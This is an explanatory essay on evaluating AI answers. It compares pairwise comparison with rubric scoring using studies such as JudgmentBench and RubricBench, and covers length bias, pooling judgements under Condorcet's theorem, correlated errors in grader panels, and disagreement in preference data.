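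One of those human translations shows that unfamiliar wording can mislead people too. Linguists had reworded a German translation as heavily as they could while keeping its meaning. The competition's raters ranked it last of ten, but the professionals ranked it third, ahead of all the machine translations.

More recent studies compare people with trained neural networks, which are closer to reward models than to Meehl's sums. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) treated one group of professionals' error marks as the truth and ranked other groups of people alongside automatic methods. In the 2020 data, other professionals who marked errors in the same way ranked first. From 2022 onwards, the best automatic methods usually did as well as people or better. On the 2022 German translations, the best network scored 94.9% for ordering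 the systems, two groups of professionals scored 94.5% and 92.6%, and raters who gave overall scores got 66.6%. In one small test from 2023, most of the human groups did no better than old formulas such as BLEU.

Proietti and colleagues don't think this proves that machines now judge translations as well as people. A network may beat a second group of professionals only because it better matches the habits of the first group, whose ratings are treated as correct. The translations may also have become too similar in quality to test judges well. On the 2024 data, a method that judged only fluency and ignored meaning did about as well as the human raters, which could happen if most of the remaining differences between translations were in fluency.

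A proper test for model answers wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could start with questions that have known answers, or with the pairs of programs that the 18 developers judged, and choose a few rules before looking at the results. One rule could be to choose the longer answer, another to reject any answer that cites a nonexistent source, and a third to ask the model the same question many times and choose the most common answer. That last rule should do well when the model's mistakes vary between attempts, but badly when it keeps making the same one.

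## Do raters judge better with a rubric or by overall impression?

A rule like "choose the longer answer" takes no judgement to apply, but few developers would trust such a crude rule to grade legal or medical advice. They usually compromise by using a rubric, where raters judge each criterion and a fixed rule adds up the points.

The older research predicts that scoring with a rubric will beat an overall impression. Einhorn's formula beat the pathologists who had supplied its ratings, and the risk-assessment tools that Viljoen's group studied, which also add up scored items, beat unstructured judgement. A rubric should also keep a rater from judging one answer mostly on accuracy and the next mostly on tone. But in the most direct test so far, on legal work, raters did much worse with a rubric than by overall impression.

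### Fifty-one lawyers and two methods

Yang and colleagues ran this test for JudgmentBench on 30 tasks from a private collection that former lawyers at large firms had written for Harvey, a legal AI company. One task was to draft counter-arguments to a brief, and another was to list everything the parties must do before a share purchase can close. Each task had a rubric written by legal experts and reviewed by other experts. The rubrics had 2 to 26 items, with an average of 13. They gave points for things a good answer should contain and deducted points for faults such as invented facts.

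Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 answers per task at each of three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", so that one unusually good or bad answer couldn't decide the result. For each answer, its instructions set the same level for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and care with ambiguity. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience had looked at several ways of varying quality and thought this one realistically reflected how junior lawyers' work varies.

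The 51 lawyers who judged the answers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each of the three levels and either scored them all with the rubric or compared them in pairs, picking the better answer with no ties allowed. Lawyers switched methods from one task to the next and produced about 1,500 verdicts with each method.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
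|---|---|---|
| Pairs put in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Guessing would score 50% in the first row, where a tied rubric score counts as half right. The second row combines all the lawyers' verdicts on a task into one ranking of the three levels, and guessing would average 0. The gap is much wider there because pooling many judgements turns the comparisons' modest edge over guessing into a nearly perfect ranking, but does little for the rubric, which had almost no edge. The pooled comparisons ranked the excellent level above the good one on 25 of the 30 tasks, while the pooled rubric scores did so on 16, about as many as guessing would.

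### How much of the advantage was length?

The answers meant to be better were also longer. A typical excellent answer had twice as many words as the intermediate answer to the same task. Someone who always chose the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of pairs, far more often than the lawyers did.

We can learn very little about the lawyers from this result, even though it looks like another simple rule beating the experts. The researchers' instructions changed length along with everything else, so the longer answer was almost always the one the answer key marked as better. A lawyer who only slightly preferred longer answers would have scored well above 50% without noticing anything about the legal analysis.

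The lawyers also worked quickly. The gaps in length suggest that a set of three answers ran to roughly 4,000 or 5,000 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Three comparisons typically took about six minutes, so many lawyers must have skimmed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the time saved may have come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer. Lawyers chose the intended answer more often when they took longer than the median time (70.8% against 64.9%), but haste can't be the whole explanation.

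To measure the effect of length, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers and reversed the length difference in 300 pairs of answers. They kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was longer by the same amount it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the rewritten one had about 2,000. The lawyers had chosen the excellent answer 70.3% of the time in the original pairs, but they chose it 43.7% of the time after the lengths were reversed.

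Yang and colleagues split these figures into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that goes with everything else. They assume that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $L = 0.133$, and adding them gives $Q = 0.070$. The lawyers' original advantage over guessing was 0.203, so about 66% of it was associated with length. With only 12 lawyers, that share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 94%.

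On this model, lawyers comparing answers of equal length would choose the excellent one 57% of the time. That is close to the rubric's 54.2%, so most of the gap between the methods may come from differences in answer length. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different sets of pairs and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

Some of the length effect may have been good judgement. Legal work often improves when it covers more exceptions and risks, and a model that has to double the length of its answer will probably add some useful points along with the padding. The lawyers also didn't judge by length alone. When the lengths were reversed, they went from 70% to 44%, while a person who always chose the longer answer would have gone from nearly 100% to 0%.

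Lawyers with up to seven years in practice chose the intended answer in about 74% of comparisons, while those with 20 years or more did so in only 56%. The seven lawyers in the more experienced group may have valued things that the six listed qualities left out. Or they may have been less impressed by length, in which case they were the best judges in the study even though they chose the intended answer least often.

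### Items that rarely separate the answers

Even if length explains most of the comparisons' success, the rubric's failure still needs explaining, because experts wrote it for these exact tasks. The researchers checked whether answers from the higher level got more points on each rubric item that could earn points. The two answers tied about three quarters of the time. When they didn't tie, the higher-level answer got more points only 53% to 57% of the time.

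Adding up such items can't achieve much. Suppose a rubric has 12 items worth one point each. On average nine will tie, and if each of the other three favours the better answer with a probability of 55%, the total will favour it about 57% of the time. To reach the 67% that the lawyers achieved by comparing, a rubric of this kind would need about 19 items that differed between the two answers, or about 76 items in all. (This assumes that the items are independent, and overlapping items would do worse.)

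Two things may have made the items look weaker than they were. Many of the item comparisons used scores from two different lawyers, so some differences arose because one lawyer was stricter. The items also covered the six qualities unevenly. In five rubrics the researchers checked, 80% of the items matched one of the qualities, but most of those concerned completeness. Such an item can show that a memo mentions a deadline without showing how well the memo reasons about it.

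The rubric didn't remove noise, either. When more than one lawyer happened to score the same answer, the reliability of their scores was only 0.44. The lawyers all added up points by the same rule, but they disagreed about which points the answer had earned.

### Model graders on the same answers

Yang and colleagues also gave the answers to eight model graders, and all eight put more pairs in the intended order when they compared the answers than when they scored them with the rubric. The table shows five of these graders next to the lawyers.

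| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

A stronger preference for length would also produce the high figures for comparison, so they don't prove that these models judge legal work better than lawyers do. And since a Claude model wrote the answers, the Claude graders may have applied the same standard of "excellent" that was used in writing them.

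The low figures for the rubric are more informative, because some are worse than guessing. For GPT-5.4, the researchers traced this to the penalties. GPT-5.4 awarded more points to answers of higher intended quality, from 9.4 for intermediate answers to 9.9 for good ones and 10.3 for excellent ones. But its deductions rose more overall, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the excellent answers had the lowest totals. The rubric deducted points for every occurrence of a fault, and graders have more places to find one in a longer answer.

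Without the penalties, GPT-5.4's scores put the excellent level above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. The lawyers' scores changed little, from 57% to 63%. So a scoring rule's arithmetic can produce the wrong ranking even when the grader identifies the merits correctly, and a developer wouldn't notice this by reading the items one at a time.

The test may be unrealistic because real answers seldom get better or worse in all six respects at once. The researchers had the model write answers with mixed strengths, such as deep analysis with imprecise wording. GPT-5.4 put 58% of these pairs in the intended order by comparing the answers and 45% by using the rubric, nearly the same gap as before. No lawyers judged the mixed answers.

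### A checklist that seems to work

A second study appears to show the opposite. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers from public datasets that record which answer people preferred, and wrote a short rubric for each pair, usually with four to six yes-or-no items. Two people with relevant expertise then judged 100 of the pairs, once with these rubrics and once with rubrics Gemini had written. Gemini also judged the same pairs with both sets of rubrics.

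| Judge | With human-written rubrics | With generated rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

Ninety-two per cent is far above anything the lawyers achieved. The study shows that people did much better with a good rubric than with a bad one, but it can't show that they do better with a rubric than without, because nobody judged the pairs without one.

Seven models did judge the pairs without a rubric, and they were right between 39% and 57% of the time. With the human-written rubrics, they were right between 73% and 85% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues had chosen pairs that were hard to judge at a glance. They kept a pair if, for example, the rejected answer was at least one and a half times as long as the preferred one, was better formatted, or sounded more confident. Each study used material that suited the method that did better, because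 quick impressions often pointed to the wrong answer in these pairs, while a quick impression of length nearly always pointed to the right one in the lawyers' test.

The way the researchers wrote the rubrics also raised accuracy. One user asked a model, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. One answer asked for the rate, and the other assumed 3% and calculated the savings. The human-written rubric requires an answer to notice that the rate is missing, ask for it, and avoid calculating with a guess. A rater with that rubric knows which answer should win almost before reading them. Some users would have been happy with a rough figure at 3%, but a rater following the rubric can't count that in the second answer's favor.

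The rubric writers didn't see the answers, so they couldn't simply describe the winner. But two people drafted each rubric separately, a senior reviewer kept only what both agreed on, and the team tested some of the rubrics on other answers to check that they separated good answers from bad ones. This process tends to find the requirement that decides most people's preferences. The "right" verdicts were themselves people's preferences, so the 92% partly measures how well the rubrics conveyed one group's priorities to two more people. Developers need this when they want many raters to apply the same policy, but it isn't evidence that the raters became better at finding the truth.

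These rubrics also left the judge to weigh the items against each other. The items carried no points, and the judge read the two answers side by side, checked them against the list and chose one. When both answers failed a requirement, or both met all of them, the judge had to decide what mattered more. In Meehl's terms this is still clinical judgement, with better advice about what to look for. Yang and colleagues suggest that a rubric could similarly guide comparisons in legal work instead of replacing them, but they didn't test this.

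### Who writes the rubric?

The drop from 92% to 61% shows how much the result depends on the rubric's items. In one RubricBench example, a user asked for Java code to convert SQL database queries into another system's format "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric gave credit for admitting this and covering a clearly stated part of the job. The generated rubric required particular software libraries and coverage of literally every case, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything. Across the whole set, five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human-written items, and more than half of the items they produced matched nothing in the human version.

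Better methods have helped only a little on the RubricBench pairs. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics for each task, keep the one that best separated a strong model's answers from a weak model's, and then add and remove items over two rounds. The final rubrics' scores matched people's preferences on 59.8% of the pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs with nearly equal scores. On four other collections of tasks, the generated rubrics' rankings of eight models' answers agreed only roughly with those from experts' rubrics, with an average rank correlation of 0.43.

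Experts' rubrics also differ from each other. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), several people independently wrote rubrics for the same questions about business cases, using the same reference solutions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 items, and two rubrics for the same question typically differed by 3.6 items. So a rubric moves some of the disagreement from the scoring to the writing, where it is harder to see because everyone later uses the same list. The same people rated every automatically generated rubric they saw as acceptable or mainly acceptable. Given the RubricBench results, this is weak evidence that those rubrics are good, since a list can look sensible and still leave out the most important requirement.

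Rubric items can also be learned from comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, more often on law and science than on the arts and daily life. A model trained on their choices to write rubrics produced scores that matched the experts' preferences on 65.7% of new pairs.

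The learned rubrics have room to improve beyond 71.4%, which the researchers treat as a practical upper limit for any such model. A consistent rule can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each expert picks the better report 83% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts will then agree about 72% of the time ($0.83^2 + 0.17^2$), close to the real figure. A rule that always picked the better report would match any one expert 83% of the time and the majority of three about 92% of the time. This is how Goldberg's copies could beat the psychologists they imitated.

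### What essay examiners found

Schools have argued about rubrics for much longer than AI developers have. Exam boards in England mark pupils' essays with detailed schemes, which work like rubrics with graded levels instead of yes-or-no items. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) explains that boards have tried to make marking more reliable by adding detail to the schemes, training markers, and checking markers' work with essays that have already been marked. The results have been disappointing, because markers still have to interpret the wording of the scheme. In one scheme for 16-year-olds, for example, they must decide whether an essay has an "ambitious" range of sentence structures (the top level), a "wide" range (the next) or simply "a range" (the third).

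Pairwise comparison, which education researchers call comparative judgement, became popular as an alternative. Its supporters argue that people are better at picking the stronger of two essays than at marking a single essay, and they report very high reliability for the method. But Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, suspected that the method benefited more from the number of judgements and the statistics than from the comparisons themselves.

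Benton and Gallacher used 150 essays from an English exam. Seventeen markers had each marked every essay, and two other groups of examiners had compared the essays in pairs, with each essay appearing in about 14 comparisons. Benton and Gallacher also checked the scores against the same pupils' results in other English assessments. Scores from the comparisons agreed better with those results than a single marker's marks did.

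The researchers then adjusted the marks for how strict or generous each marker was. This removed almost half of one comparison exercise's advantage and all of the other's. Next they simulated comparisons using only the marks. For each pair of essays an examiner had compared, they treated the essay that a marker had given more marks as the winner. The scores from these simulated comparisons predicted the pupils' other results about as well as scores from real comparisons did. For these essays, comparing was faster than marking but didn't produce better judgements. Comparing two essays took three and a half minutes, while marking one took about seven.

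The same study shows why reliability figures for comparison should be read with care. The reported reliability was 0.97 in the exercise where a computer picked informative pairs as judging went on, and 0.72 in the exercise with random pairs. Yet the scores from random pairs predicted pupils' other results better, so the 0.97 figure was almost certainly inflated.

Neither of Benton and Gallacher's explanations fits the lawyers' results. JudgmentBench collected nearly equal numbers of judgements with the two methods. Strictness can't explain the gap, because a lawyer who used the rubric on a task scored all three levels, so a harsh lawyer would have lowered all three averages together. The two studies also used different kinds of scoring. The essay markers placed whole essays on broad scales totalling 40 marks, which leaves room for an overall sense of quality. The lawyers mostly checked for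 particular points, many of which appeared in both stronger and weaker answers.

### Halo effects and qualities that are hard to list

Education researchers have two standard explanations for disappointing rubrics, and the lawyers' results fit neither very well.

The first is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the score for each item. Hosking's crowd workers seem to have shown it when they marked off-topic answers as false. Adding up items helps mainly because separate errors partly cancel out, and a halo effect weakens that cancellation. Suppose a rater scores five items, and the error in each score has a variance of 2. If the errors are independent, averaging the five scores cuts the variance to 0.4. If half of that variance comes from a shared overall impression, averaging reduces only the other half, and the variance falls only to 1.2.

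The lawyers, though, seem to have followed the rubric items rather than their overall impressions. If a halo effect had dominated their scoring, their rubric totals would have followed those impressions and should have recovered the intended order nearly as well as the comparisons did.

The clearest evidence of rubric items influencing each other comes from models. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had GPT-4o and a Llama model, both now old, check how well answers followed instructions. They measured agreement with human experts by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 0.46 when it judged each item separately, but only 0.17 when it judged all the items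 together, because it then tended to answer "yes" to everything. Llama's results were almost the same. On school essays, separating the items usually helped too, but much less.

Splitting the judgement into items didn't reliably beat asking for one overall score. On instruction-following, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts' overall scores was 0.54, higher than its agreement on the checklist. Adding examples and background information often helped with the essays. In one set, it raised GPT-4o's agreement with people about word choice from 0.44 to 0.55.

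Huynh and colleagues also compared two sets of scores from the same three experts, who had given each answer an overall score and gone through its checklist. The correlation between the two sets was only a little over 0.5, which means that, ignoring ties, the two methods disagreed about which answer was better in nearly a quarter of pairs. The checklist gave every item the same weight, which the experts presumably did not do when they gave overall scores.

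The other explanation for weak rubrics is tacit quality, merits that experienced people recognise but can't easily list in advance. Yang and colleagues suggest persuasive force and strategic judgement as examples in law. Kahneman and Klein's nurses, who could spot an infected baby before they could say how, show that such knowledge exists. But if tacit quality explained the lawyers' results, comparing answers should have helped the most experienced lawyers most. Its advantage over the rubric was smallest for them, at five percentage points, against 19 for lawyers with four to seven years in practice. That pattern fits a simpler explanation, that comparing two answers is easier for everyone, or that length is easier for everyone to see.

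### Why a rubric can fail where a formula succeeds

This doesn't contradict Meehl, who compared two ways of combining the same facts. The lawyers who used a rubric looked for different things from those who compared answers, and they judged each answer by itself. Either difference, or the adding up of points, could have caused their scores to fail.

A rubric fixes how points are added up, but raters still differ in the points they award. Two lawyers scoring the same memo with the same rubric often give different scores. This was less of a problem in Burgess's parole study, where many of the facts came from a file, so two clerks would give a prisoner nearly the same score.

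The items also need to be good evidence of quality, because if they aren't, no way of adding them up will help. Equal weights work well when every cue points in the right direction, and the formulas in the older studies were tested against outcomes such as a broken parole or a patient's death. Rubric items are usually based only on the opinion of the people who wrote them. Nobody has shown that memos with more points on Harvey's rubrics lead to fewer lost cases or fewer corrections by a senior partner. In JudgmentBench the items rarely separated better answers from worse ones, perhaps partly because the researchers deliberately kept the differences in quality modest so that the comparisons wouldn't be too easy.

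Rubric items that require judgement can still work. Wittman's scale for patients with schizophrenia was full of interpretive items, and it beat the hospital staff's overall predictions. Researchers could test whether the same is true of model answers by repeating Einhorn's study with lawyers instead of pathologists. Each lawyer would rate several features of a memo on a graded scale and then give an overall verdict. The researchers would add up the ratings and check both the total and the verdict against an independent measure, such as serious errors that a slower review later confirmed. Until then, the case for rubrics is strongest for items that anyone can check, such as whether a cited statute exists.

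## How much does pooling many judgements help?

In the JudgmentBench study, pooling improved the lawyers' comparisons far more than their rubric scores. Pooling can turn a modest difference in individual accuracy into a large one if people don't all make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet explained this effect in 1785. Suppose $n$ people each choose between two answers, and each has a probability $p$ of choosing the better one. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. If $n$ is odd, the chance that the majority is right is

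$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ people are right. If $p$ is above one half, $P$ approaches 1 as the group grows. If $p$ is below one half, $P$ approaches 0, so a larger group does worse. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, say the result "rests on a knife's edge" for this reason. The table applies the formula to three accuracy figures from the lawyers' study.

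| One judgement | Majority of 3 | Majority of 17 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.9% (comparing memos) | 74% | 93% | over 99% |
| 54.2% (using the rubric) | 56% | 64% | 80% |
| 43.7% (comparing, with lengths reversed) | 41% | 30% | 10% |

The 17-person column applies here because an average of 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels on each task. Three pairs of levels on 30 tasks made 90 contests. The pooled comparisons favoured the intended level in 82 of them (91%), and the pooled rubric scores did so in 51 (57%). Pooling therefore widened the gap between the two methods from 13 percentage points to 34.

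These results are close to the theorem's 93% and 64%, but this is partly luck, because the study didn't meet the theorem's conditions. Yang and colleagues averaged the rubric scores instead of counting votes, so one very high or low score could outweigh several others. Lawyers also differed in accuracy, and some tasks were probably harder than others, which can make majorities much less accurate. If lawyers were right 80% of the time on half the tasks and 54% on the rest, their average would still be 67%, but majorities of 17 would be right only 81% of the time.

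A rough check shows little sign that the lawyers' mistakes were correlated. Two lawyers who compared the same levels on the same task preferred the same level 55.3% of the time. Independent judges who are each right 66.9% of the time would agree $0.669^2 + 0.331^2$, or 55.7%, of the time.

But the lawyers rarely saw the same memos, since each level had 50 versions, so pooling averaged out the quirks of the memos as well as those of the lawyers. Seventeen lawyers judging a single pair would probably share more mistakes, for example if the better memo opened badly. The check also can't detect a shared preference for length, because the memo the researchers counted as better was nearly always the longer one.

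### When judges make the same mistakes

Suppose $n$ raters score an answer, their errors all have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and any two raters' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The error in their average then has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)$$

Independent raters would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The group is therefore worth only this many independent raters:

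$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between raters' errors, $\rho$, is 0.3, 17 raters are worth 2.9 independent ones. A thousand are worth 3.3, and no number can be worth more than $1/\rho$. If the correlation is 0.8, adding a second rater is worth only a ninth of an independent one. The formula is exact for averages and only a rough guide for votes, but it suggests that 17 such lawyers comparing memos would do about as well as three independent ones, who would be right 74% of the time, compared with 93% for 17 independent lawyers.

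A bias that affects all judges equally is worse still, because pooling doesn't reduce it. When the lengths were reversed, single lawyers chose the excellent memo 43.7% of the time. A majority of 17 independent lawyers would choose it only 30% of the time, and the extra judges would make the wrong verdict look more certain.

Averaging did not help when GPT-5.4 scored the memos with the rubric. Its individual scores put 42.7% of pairs in the intended order. After the researchers averaged its scores for each level, only 33 of the 90 contests (37%) were in the intended order. GPT-5.4 consistently gave longer memos extra penalties, and averaging preserved that error.

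Yang and colleagues make the same point about people. As more lawyers use a rubric, their average score settles on whatever the rubric measures. If the rubric gives points for the wrong things, recruiting more lawyers won't help.

### Giving better raters more weight

A simple majority counts the best rater and the worst rater equally. If we know how often each person is right, and their mistakes are independent, the best rule gives a person with accuracy $p$ a weight of

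$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the opposite answer. Abramowitz and colleagues give the example of five experts who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. The best expert has a weight of 2.20, and the other four have a combined weight of 2.06. The rule therefore always follows the best expert and is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for a simple majority.

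The weights needn't be exact. In the same example, the weighted vote is still right 89.8% of the time when the person setting the weights is right only 60% of the time and judges each expert by how often the two of them would agree. But if that person is wrong more often than right, all five experts get negative weights. In simulations where reviewers' skills were spread evenly over a range that extended below 50%, taking one reviewer off the panel to weight the others usually made the result worse.

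Developers seldom know how accurate their raters are. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate raters' accuracy without an answer key. The method can start by treating the majority's verdicts as correct. It estimates each rater's error rates from those verdicts, uses the error rates to weight the votes and produce new verdicts, and repeats both steps until the verdicts stop changing.

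The method also distinguishes between missing a bad answer and wrongly flagging a good one. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the resulting weighted vote in *CalibratedRubric*. Suppose a rater flags a share $s$ of bad answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of good ones. If this rater flags an answer, that adds $\ln(s/f)$ to the evidence that it is bad. Not flagging it adds $\ln\frac{1-s}{1-f}$, which is negative for any useful rater.

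For example, Dana flags 90% of bad answers but also 30% of good ones, while Eli flags 40% of bad answers and only 2% of good ones. If Eli flags an answer and Dana doesn't, their log likelihood ratios add up to $3.00 - 1.95 = 1.05$. If half of all answers are bad, this one has a 74% chance of being bad, whereas a simple vote would be tied.

This method's weakness is that it assumes raters' mistakes are independent. Suppose a confident tone leads four out of five raters to accept false answers. Their majority becomes the provisional answer key, so the fifth rater, who catches the false answers, seems to be raising false alarms, and the method gives that rater's judgements less weight. Seed questions with known answers avoid this problem, but only if those answers are correct.

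The lawyers' study shows how a flawed answer key could distort the weights. The most junior lawyers matched the intended order more often than the most senior ones (about 74% against 56%), so the weighting formula would give each junior lawyer more than four times the weight of a senior one. If the senior lawyers matched it less often only because they were less impressed by length, the formula would give the best judges the least weight.

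### Is disagreement a mistake at all?

So far we have assumed that one answer really is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) question this assumption for data used to train reward models. They studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two large collections of answer pairs in which several people judged each pair. People preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers excluded pairs where everyone's preference was slight.

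The researchers then read samples of these pairs to work out why people had disagreed. Some pairs had more than one likely cause.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. For example, one user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and a sensible person could prefer either.

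The evidence for this conclusion is indirect, because the researchers inferred people's reasons from the answers. Two people who disagree about a long answer may have different tastes, or one may have missed that it repeats itself. The study also compared different people's verdicts on the same pair, but researchers need more than one verdict from the same person to distinguish a stable taste from a passing mood.

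In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 students judged 720 pairs of answers, with two students judging each pair. On one occasion they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and on another they compared the two directly. Both methods let them favour either answer or neither.

When a student judged answers both by comparing them directly and by scoring them separately, the two sets of preferences matched 60% of the time. Two different students matched 59% of the time when both compared the answers directly, and 54% when both scored them separately. By this measure, students agreed with themselves hardly more than with each other, which is hard to explain if most disagreement comes from stable tastes. Taste probably plays some part, though, because a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.50 for the same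 student and about 0.40 for different students.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that few pairs caused strong disagreement under both methods, and they conclude that hardly any answers are inherently ambiguous. Their data can't establish this, because only two people judged each pair. If opinion on an answer is evenly split, two people chosen at random will agree half the time, so many divisive answers would have looked uncontroversial under at least one method.

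When people do have different tastes, the jury theorem's arithmetic still applies, but pooling reveals the majority's taste instead of the truth. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers. Most users in a random group of 17 will favour the short answer 80% of the time, and most in a group of 101 will do so 98% of the time. The pooled verdict looks almost certain, although 40% of all users would choose the other answer.

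A reward model trained on such verdicts can inherit this false certainty. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's pooled scores, which run from 1 to 5. When people agreed on the better answer, the model scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average. When some people strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the average gap was still 1.34 points. The researchers also trained a model on every person's verdict to predict a range of scores for each answer, and it was better at recognising pairs that would divide people.

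### Panels of model graders

Running several model graders costs much less than hiring 17 lawyers, so developers often pool the graders' verdicts. But the evidence suggests that the graders' mistakes are not independent, even when the models come from different companies.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three language models with Jev, a much cheaper grader that gives a probability for each permitted verdict but no explanation. They used 5,003 rubric judgements that also had human verdicts. On the mistakes Jev was most confident about, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's answer. If the mistakes had been independent, about 50% would have.

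A "mistake" here means a disagreement with the human verdict, and some human verdicts may have been wrong. On most of the graded scales, Jev and the language models all gave lower scores than people did, perhaps because people followed unwritten conventions about generosity. The graders could have learned such conventions from examples. But if a developer wants to match human judgement and the graders all score too low, adding more of the same graders won't fix the problem.

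Graders agree much less when they have no recorded answer to check against. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), panels of three models judged reviews of scientific papers. When they checked whether a review had caught an error that the researchers had planted and recorded, any two graders' votes had a correlation of at least 0.90, and a single grader would probably have been enough. When they decided whether a criticism of an unaltered paper was justified, the correlations were between 0.32 and 0.58.

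Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether disagreement within a panel of five graders is a sign of an unclear rubric. They broke each rubric into small requirements, found the ones that divided the graders most, and had another model rewrite them more clearly. They did this without consulting human verdicts. For comparison, the same model rewrote an equal number of requirements chosen at random from the rest.

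On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed requirements raised the graders' agreement with each other from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for larger groups. Rewriting the other requirements had almost no effect, so the method had identified the wording that divided the graders. But the panel's rank correlation with expert ratings barely changed, going from 0.50 to 0.49. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, neither the graders' agreement with each other nor their agreement with experts clearly improved.

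Han and Kim's explanation is that a model rewriting an unclear requirement has to choose one of several possible meanings. The graders then all apply that meaning, which may not be the one the experts intended. The results don't rule out a small gain in accuracy, and three of the five graders came from the same family as the model that did the rewriting. Still, the results are a good reason to check a clarified rubric against human verdicts before using it.

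Chen and colleagues removed disputed rubric items instead of rewriting them. Their rule estimates how often graders will be unanimous about an item by dividing the number of unanimous verdicts plus one by the number of answers plus two. An item with unanimous verdicts on 18 of 20 answers scores $19/22$, or 0.86, and stays in the rubric under the strictest cut-off they tried, 0.80. An item with 14 out of 20 scores 0.68 and is removed. The rule needs at least three graders to be informative.

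On the lawyers' data, Chen and colleagues raised the graders' agreement with human verdicts from 0.60 to 0.74 by leaving out the items that graders found hard, which made the task easier. This result doesn't contradict Han and Kim's study, in which the graders judged the same qualities before and after.

The items that remain after disputed ones are removed may be easier to judge without being better evidence of quality. On the legal items, unanimity among the graders correlated only weakly (0.13) with correct judgements. The graders were more likely than people to say that an answer met the requirements, and removing disputed items didn't fully correct this shared leniency.

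Panels can also provide the reward used to train a model. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained a small model to answer medical questions using scores from two graders. The model scored 0.296 on a medical test when it learned from one grader, 0.338 with the other, and 0.307 with their average, because the worse grader's scores offset some of the benefit of the better one's. When the researchers ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the graders disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347. This was only slightly better than using the better grader alone, but it suggests that disagreement can help developers identify scores they shouldn't trust.

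### Requiring every grader to agree

When a developer is looking for rare failures, it can make sense to raise an alarm only if every grader does, rather than if a majority do. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and a grader catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. The grader will raise 90 true alarms and 1,998 false ones. If three such graders made independent mistakes and all had to agree, they would raise about 73 true alarms and one false one.

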